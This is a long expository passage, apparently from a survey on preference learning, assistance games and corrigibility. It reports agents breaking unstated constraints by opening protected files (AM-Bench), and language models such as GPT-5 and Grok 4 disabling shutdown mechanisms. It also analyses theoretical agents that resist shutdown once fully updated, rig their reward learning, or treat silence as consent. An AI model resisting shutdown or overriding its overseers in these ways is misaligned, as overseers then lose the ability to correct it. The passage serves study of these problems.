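With the narrow prior, the most informative yes-or-no question splits the range in half, but its answer doesn't help the robot choose a batch. The question about 5/9 gives less information but is worth more, because the best batch changes at 5/9. A robot that considered only its largest regret would see no reason to ask either question.

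Information gain is popular anyway, partly because the robot doesn't have to work out a new plan for every possible answer. It also makes sense when the robot will face many later tasks that nobody can list in advance, since a fact that doesn't matter for the current task may affect a later decision.

Information gain also tends to produce questions that people can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compares it with volume removal, a popular method for ruling out as many candidate weights as possible. If a robot might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical; information gain gives that question a score of zero.

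In their user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a robot arm. For each task, each person got 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated tasks.

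### Wrong answers

People sometimes misread a question or press the wrong button, which reduces what the question is worth. Under its original prior, the coffee robot assigns a 70% chance that the person doesn't mind it crossing the rug. Without asking, it takes the detour, worth 4. A reliable answer would let it cross whenever the person doesn't mind, which raises the average to 5.4.

Suppose instead that the answer is right with probability q. A correct "I don't mind" gains 2, and a mistaken one loses 7, so the question is worth

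0.7 × q × 2 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 7 = 3.5q − 2.1.

At q = 0.8 the question is worth 0.7, half as much as with a reliable answer. At q = 0.6 it is worth nothing, because the robot should take the detour whatever the answer. Asking does harm if the robot trusts the answers too much. If they are no better than a coin toss but the robot treats them as reliable, it loses 0.35 on average by asking.

Some questions get no reply. If the chance of a reply doesn't depend on what the person wants, a question's expected value is its value when answered multiplied by that chance. A question worth 17.5 when answered is therefore worth 3.5 to a robot whose owner answers one message in five. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, use this idea to choose the form of a question as well as its subject. Their robot can ask for feedback such as approval, a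 correction, a ranking or a demonstration, and each form has its own chance of getting a response and takes its own amount of human effort. They assume that any response is immediate and accurate.

### When to stop asking

A robot should ask only if the answer is worth more than the interruption. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a penalty in the same units as information, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this stopping rule is optimal, but only compared with asking a list of questions fixed in advance. A robot that picks each question in light of the previous answer can sometimes do better by continuing to ask.

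The same problem arises when information matters only for the robot's decision. Suppose θ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and each question reduces the robot's reward by 0.47. The best single question, whether θ is above 5/9, is worth 0.44, so a robot that looks one question ahead won't ask it. But if it did ask and the answer was no, asking whether θ is below 4/9 would be worth 0.57. On average, the whole plan adds 0.89 to the reward and asking the questions subtracts 0.84, so the robot should ask the first question.

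Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study how much an agent loses by asking questions over a long period. Their agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain outcomes, doesn't know how much the person values each outcome, and loses 1 for every question. If it keeps asking at a fixed rate, say every tenth step, it loses an average of at least 0.1 per step. If it asks only during an opening phase, there is always some chance that it misses the best action and repeats that mistake for as long as it runs. In both cases the total loss grows in proportion to time.

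Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one candidate reward at random and acts as if it were true, fails in a different way: the agent never asks. Asking always lowers the reward by 1 and every other action earns at least zero, so asking is never the best action under any candidate. Jeon and Van Roy get better results from information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward an action is expected to give up against the information it is expected to provide, and whose total loss grows more slowly than time.

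### Robots that ask about their reward

Inverse reward design treats a designer's written reward as evidence of the reward she intended. It leaves some weights unknown because the designer has only shown which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who designs a program to buy her plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, a nonstop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she has left out the penalty for overnight flights. The program later buys her an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

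In their method, the designer sees a small set of reward functions and picks the one that works best in the training environment. Alice's program could offer her two rewards that both ignore layovers. With one, the program would choose a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but by choosing the $8 one she shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

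Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid of 100 squares with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A simulated designer answered 20 questions about one training environment. The program then planned for the posterior mean reward in 100 new environments. Small sets of rewards chosen at random led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and sets chosen for information gain reduced regret further.

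Reducing the agent's uncertainty doesn't guarantee success. In one result, the true reward included interactions between features but the agent assumed a simple weighted sum, and its questions left it with little uncertainty but high regret. The method also doesn't solve the lava problem, since its questions cover only the training environment.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tries to fix this by having the robot keep asking questions after deployment. The robot groups the environments it encounters into batches and asks about each batch. In the meantime it plans cautiously, either for the worst case among a sample of rewards or for the mean minus a penalty for variance. Liampas reports that this method learned the reward more efficiently and accurately than earlier ones and adapted quickly to new features. But it requires more work from the person, who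 has to answer the same question separately for every environment in the batch.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that can interrupt its task to ask which of two actions a person prefers. It asks only if the expected improvement in its next decision exceeds a threshold. The paper's formula for that improvement would make every question worth zero, because it averages the best value under each candidate reward, and the person's answer doesn't change that average in expectation. The paper's verbal description gives the right quantity, which is the change in the value of the action that is best on average across the candidate rewards.

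In a simulated driving study with 22 people, one car asked 8.2 questions on average and never repeated one on consecutive steps. A second car, which asked whenever it was very uncertain, averaged 10.3 questions, of which 8.5 were repeats. For people who cared most about speed, the first car's average speed differed from their preferred speed by 8%, compared with 15% for the second. The second car repeated questions because uncertainty alone triggered them, so when an answer didn't reduce the uncertainty, it asked the same question again.

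### A prior that helps a robot ask

A robot may learn the wrong lesson from watching someone do a task. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a knife may avoid the stove but forget to keep the blade away from other people. The robot may conclude that the distance to people doesn't matter, and its first few questions are then needed to correct that belief.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the prior before the robot asks anything. Their method starts with an estimate of which features the person taught well, which the person neglected, and which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, replaces its beliefs about the neglected ones with a flat prior, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. Almost all its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by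 information gain, it asks about those.

A simulated robot arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

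This prior suits a robot that can ask, but it could be a poor one for a robot that can't. The mean weight on every neglected feature is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward and gets no answers would ignore the person standing next to the knife. A robot would also ignore a well-taught feature at first if it wrongly classed that feature as neglected.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, in which some questions came with an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. The corrected prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether a robot can work out that list itself.

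Explanations made the questions easier, but in simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. A person who attends only to the distance from the laptop reveals nothing about how to trade that distance off against keeping the cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

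### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The value of a question is an average, so it gives no guarantee against disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for such a guarantee in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, but it tries to maximise their product over T steps. It can generalise a little, because what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

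If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero as the number of steps T grows, catastrophe provably becomes almost certain in some worlds, even though the mentor would avoid it entirely.

The proof divides the situations into sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the next. Suppose there are 100 sections and the wrong action carries an average risk of 0.25%. An agent that never asks and guesses wrong in half of the sections has about a four in a million chance of surviving 10,000 steps. An agent that asks once in each section is certain to survive. But for any such schedule of questions, there is a world with more sections than the agent will ask about.

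The agent can do better if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows whichever policies have matched the mentor's answers so far. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor took the action it is considering. As T grows, both its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks fall to zero.

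The agent asks few questions only in the long run, though. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, that is 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An agent that can't ask questions gets no guarantee of this kind, because in this model the mentor is its only source of evidence about what is safe.

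### Language models that ask or assume

Programs built on language models now carry out long tasks from short written requests that often leave out details. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to let these programs ask for what is missing. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting important details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. Each model tried every incomplete task three times without help and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing details. In each condition, a task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

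The table shows the results for 100 incomplete tasks that involve using various software tools.

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, can't ask | Incomplete, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered more than half of what each model had lost, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which asked least. The researchers chose half of these versions because models kept failing them without the missing detail, so missing details probably do less harm in everyday requests.

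Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When they described the user as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions, which raised its average progress by 16.7 percentage points. With the ordinary instructions, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. When they described the user as waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points, so the 80 extra questions added only 2.3 points.

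Extra questions can make results worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that success at programming tasks often levels off or declines as a model asks more questions, because irrelevant answers clutter the information it works from. In theory an agent can ignore a useless answer, but a language model may fail to. The paper's model, trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer, matched GPT-5's performance while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

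The worth of a question also depends on when the model asks it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, an answer may come too late to affect some of the work already done.

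A newer experiment comes closer to the case of an agent without feedback, because nobody answered the agents' questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work). Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing, and there were 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every constraint in the complete version, including any it hadn't been told about.

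| What was missing | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

For the last column, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task under the complete request. This assumes the user would supply everything missing, so it is probably generous.

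When the goal was missing, the agents often got stuck, and replies would have helped many of them. Without the constraints, they finished as often as usual but nearly always did something the user had meant to forbid, such as opening protected files. The tasks included tools that made this easy, so the 4.7% does not estimate how often agents obey unstated rules in ordinary work. Replies would hardly have helped in these runs because the agents seldom asked; the estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in roughly one run in twenty.

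An agent can calculate the value of a question only from its own prior. If that prior gives almost no probability to a rule against opening the files, asking about the rule will look worthless to the agent, even if the user would have wanted to be asked.

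## Learning values while acting, and what happens when learning stops

Most methods for teaching a machine what people want first learn a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons or answers, and then act on it. Rohin Shah described this two-stage design, called reward learning, in an interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. One module interacts with the human and produces a guess about the reward, which can be a full probability distribution. A second module then maximises expected reward under that guess. It cannot get any more feedback from the human, so it does whatever is best for the mean reward.

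An assistance game includes a human, who alone knows the reward. A single module both learns the reward and chooses actions. It treats the reward parameters θ as a hidden fact about its environment, so asking the human a question or watching them is an action it can choose, like cooking or cleaning.

### Baking a pie for Alice

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two designs. In one of its examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot should make the crust, wait for Alice to get home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie.

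Suppose the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one 0, and each hour until the pie is ready subtracts 1. The crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour. A robot that guesses the filling expects 3 − 2 = 1. A robot that has to finish learning before it starts cooking waits for Alice and gets 9 − 3 = 6. A robot that makes the crust while it waits gets 9 − 2 = 7. Reward learning doesn't allow this last plan, because the robot would have to ask Alice a question partway through cooking.

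An assistant can also postpone a question until the answer would affect its actions. Shah said on the TalkRL podcast that a household robot using reward learning might sensibly ask when its owner likes to have dinner, but might also ask what colour to paint the house and where the owner would hide if aliens landed. All three answers are informative about θ. The module that asks the questions lacks information about which situations the acting module will face, so it can't rule out the question about aliens as irrelevant. An assistant plans its questions and actions together, so it can put off that question until a landing is imminent.

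An assistant can help people while it is still learning from what they do. In Shah's example, a robot loading the dishwasher notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could instead watch the whole recipe and help the next time.

Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication happens at the start. An ideal assistant can always ask first and act later, so it never does worse than an ideal reward learner. But Shah stressed that the paper compares ideal agents and doesn't consider how to build them.

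In practice, developers have mostly chosen reward learning. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* looks back on a 2019 paper about assistance games and reports that almost nobody in AI safety built on it. By 2022, the standard method was to train a neural network against a reward model, with no human acting alongside it. According to the post, this was because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

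However, how developers train a system doesn't determine how it behaves in use. Shah pointed out that developers can use human feedback to train a system that then acts like an assistant. A language model trained against a frozen reward model may still stop halfway through a task to ask its user a question, and so learn what this user wants even though it has stopped learning about the reward used in training.

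### The off-switch game

An agent that can still learn from people may have a reason to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows what she wants will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4 over acting is the value of perfect information, since the human's choice reveals whether the action is good.

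Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. She allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

This is better than acting if and only if ε is below 0.4. If the action is good with probability p instead of 0.6, deferring is worth 10(p − ε).

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
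|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 99% sure it is right will therefore overrule a human who chooses wrongly one time in fifty.

A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people are more careful when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, a human choosing between two options picks the worse one 0.7% of the time when their rewards differ by 10, but 38% of the time when they differ by only 1. A robot that is 70% sure which option is better would then defer on the important decision and make the minor one itself, which seems sensible.

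Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a version in which the robot learns the human's utility function from her stated preferences. One of their examples is a customer service agent deciding whether to refund a customer for a faulty product. They prove that the robot will always stay under the supervision of a rational human. With a human of limited rationality, it will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function. A system that produces a single best estimate doesn't meet this condition. In the table, it corresponds to the robot that rounds 60% up to 100% and never defers to anyone who sometimes errs.

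Benavoli and colleagues also show that a robot can mistake indecision for irrationality. Developers usually make people choose between two answers, even when a person can't compare them. She may then choose at random, and choose differently the next time. Suppose this happens with 30% of the pairs she sees, and she is always right about the rest. A robot that assumes every pair has a better option will see about 15% of her choices as mistakes. If it is 90% sure of its action, it will stop deferring to her, even though she never errs when she has a preference. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that the robot's model should allow for incomplete preferences, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal either.

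People can also be wrong about their own tastes. The 2019 paper behind *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* studied a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a person who has never tried durian. The robot needs a probability distribution over the person's own probability distribution, which is much harder to compute with. Deferring to this person may be of little use at first and more useful once they have tried a few foods.

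All of this requires a human who can respond. Without one, a proposal from the robot either goes ahead, which is worth 2, or doesn't, which is worth 0. Deferring then gains nothing, so the robot should act, even though it has a 40% chance of doing harm.

If the human is reachable with probability r and never errs, the result depends on how the robot treats silence. A robot that waits for permission has an expected value of 6r, which beats acting without asking only if r is above one third. A robot that goes ahead when it hears nothing has an expected value of 2 + 4r, which is never worse than acting without asking. So when the action is good on average, a robot that maximizes expected value prefers to treat silence as consent.

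### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human's decision gives it information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that once an agent has gathered all the evidence it expects to get, it will act on its best estimate and has no reason to let anyone stop it. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem follows from the same fact as Cohen's argument that expected information gain, rather than uncertainty, makes an agent cautious.

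The off-switch game shows how this happens. Suppose the robot has studied its owner and already knows she will press the switch, and after taking that into account it still thinks the action is good with probability 0.6. It will learn nothing new from the press. Deferring is now worth 0, because she will switch it off, while acting is still worth 2. The robot is as unsure about the action as it was in the original game, but it now prefers to disable the switch.

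The robot may also resist before it has finished learning. If its owner errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch and watch her until it knew what she wanted, it would get 6, minus whatever value it loses by waiting.

Scott Alexander explains the dispute over this argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In his example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and it starts making blue paperclips. Its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories. If it picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, which is the better option for the AI if what they want overlaps at least 50% with its own final goal. With 100,000 equally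 likely theories, an overlap of 0.001% would be enough.

Deference is harder to achieve than this suggests, because Yudkowsky's AI can instead refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. If all its theories are about office supplies, it will fill the world with paperclips, and people's preferences will affect only details such as the paperclips' colour.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and helped develop assistance games, replied that the example depends on an absurd prior. The AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility zero probability. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell added that a small error in the prior needn't matter, because if the AI maximises a utility function 0.1% different from the true one,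 people still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

If the AI's error in valuing any outcome is at most 0.1% of the best possible outcome's value, it loses at most 0.2%, since it might overrate its own choice and underrate the best one. That limit doesn't follow if the prior gets 999 reward weights right but omits the thousandth. The AI may then sacrifice the omitted feature completely, and the loss depends on how much people need it.

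Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end with a mean reward far from human values. Alexander declined to take a side, but identified the central disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct.

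Ryan Carey had already shown how ordinary mistakes could have this effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives small examples in which an error in the agent's reward model removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, a robot's prior might allow an action to be worth +10 or +1 but never less than zero. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake. More evidence can't correct a prior that excludes the true reward. Carey argues that a system's obedience to shutdown commands should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of it works correctly.

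Shah isn't very worried about fully updated deference itself. In a comment on Cohen's post, Shah wrote that if the prior included the truth and the agent interpreted its evidence correctly, maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the agent would stop people from shutting it down. Such an agent would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it would do what people want but not let them correct it.

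Yudkowsky also accepts this possibility and calls such a system an aligned sovereign. The two disagree more about where the main difficulty lies than about the logic. Still, an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, which is also when an agent whose obedience depends on a correct prior may resist being switched off.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty. They start from Elliott Thornley's result that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether its shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button or try to get it pressed, depending on which it prefers. Benavoli and colleagues make this preference depend on the human's instruction and give it absolute priority. If the human says "shut down", the agent ranks every option that obeys above every option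 that doesn't, and compares options on their other merits only to break ties. An ordinary penalty for disobedience wouldn't work as well, because a valuable enough task could outweigh it.

This rule would still hold after the agent stopped learning. But if the agent has to compare probabilities, absolute priority means that any reduction in the chance of missing a shutdown command would outrank every task, so the agent might spend all its time checking for one. The rule also doesn't help an agent that nobody can reach. With no instruction to obey, all its options tie under the rule, and it falls back on the mean reward.

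Some current systems don't reliably obey shutdown commands. In an experiment that Benavoli and colleagues describe, researchers warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

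### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent that learns its reward while acting may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

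Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects, on average, to learn. Such a process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the reward is then 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 from asking the father.

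They tested this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Every move cost 0.1. The standard agent split its belief equally between the two careers until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it got. The other agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and the researchers counted this as the true reward.

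| What the agent knows in advance | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

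In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its reward changes only when it hears it. In the second, it deliberately avoids feedback by staying away from both parents, because it can count the money as worth half of 10 as long as it doesn't ask.

The third case isn't riggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career. But the agent can still influence the result by choosing the parent who is easier to reach. Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. If it can swap the two goals before the toss, it will, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Each goal still has a probability of one half after the swap.

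An agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn about a fixed θ can't do any of this, provided its model of the evidence is right. Averaged over the possible observations, its belief afterward equals its belief before. The coffee robot starts with a 30% probability that the person minds it crossing the rug. It has a 48% chance of seeing a detour, which raises this to 61%, and a 52% chance of seeing the person cross, which lowers it to under 2%. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 30%. The robot can decide whether to look, but it can't make either answer more likely to be true by choosing how to look.

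A fixed prior is immune to manipulation for the simpler reason that nothing the agent does can change its beliefs about the reward. This immunity does not make the prior more accurate. In the second case in the table, an agent whose beliefs stayed evenly split between the two careers would also take the money and earn −0.1.

Designers can try to get the same immunity without giving up learning. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The other agent in the grid works this way. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore choose between settling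 the rules in advance, and risking mistakes, and leaving room for changes that the agent may try to influence.

Assistance games avoid the crudest version of the problem because the assistant can't change θ, which belongs to the human. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games also remove incentives for deception. That claim may be too strong when the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even though they share a reward and the human also plays optimally.

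### Guarantees for an assistant that keeps learning

In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first proof that an efficient algorithm would learn to play assistance games well. Earlier algorithms had worked well in experiments, but without this guarantee. The proof covers a game that repeats over T rounds. In each round, the human acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The human's wishes can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players have done.

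The players have to work out a shared code, in which the human uses actions to tell the assistant what to do. The number of possible codes grows very quickly. With ten possible values of θ and five actions each, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The researchers make the search manageable by showing that the problem has diminishing returns, so they can use known methods for such problems.

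These methods guarantee only a fraction of the best possible result. The researchers therefore measure regret as

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned).

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. If the best code would have earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee in the long run is about 0.57 per round. No algorithm that chooses its actions efficiently can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

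When the human and the assistant learn separately, their regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they start with a shared code, a table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, it grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret after 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 without the code and 100 with it, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. The proof also suggests that the human should seldom change the code and that the assistant should adapt quickly when the human does.

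The guarantee depends on the assistant seeing the reward after every round, which the robot in the original assistance game does not. Seeing the reward lets the assistant find out when it has misread a signal. If it stopped seeing rewards, it would still see the human's actions, but it would repeat any misreading until the human noticed and changed the code. If it then earned 0.05 less per round than the 63% benchmark, it would fall short by 50,000 over the next million rounds, while √T would be only 1,000.
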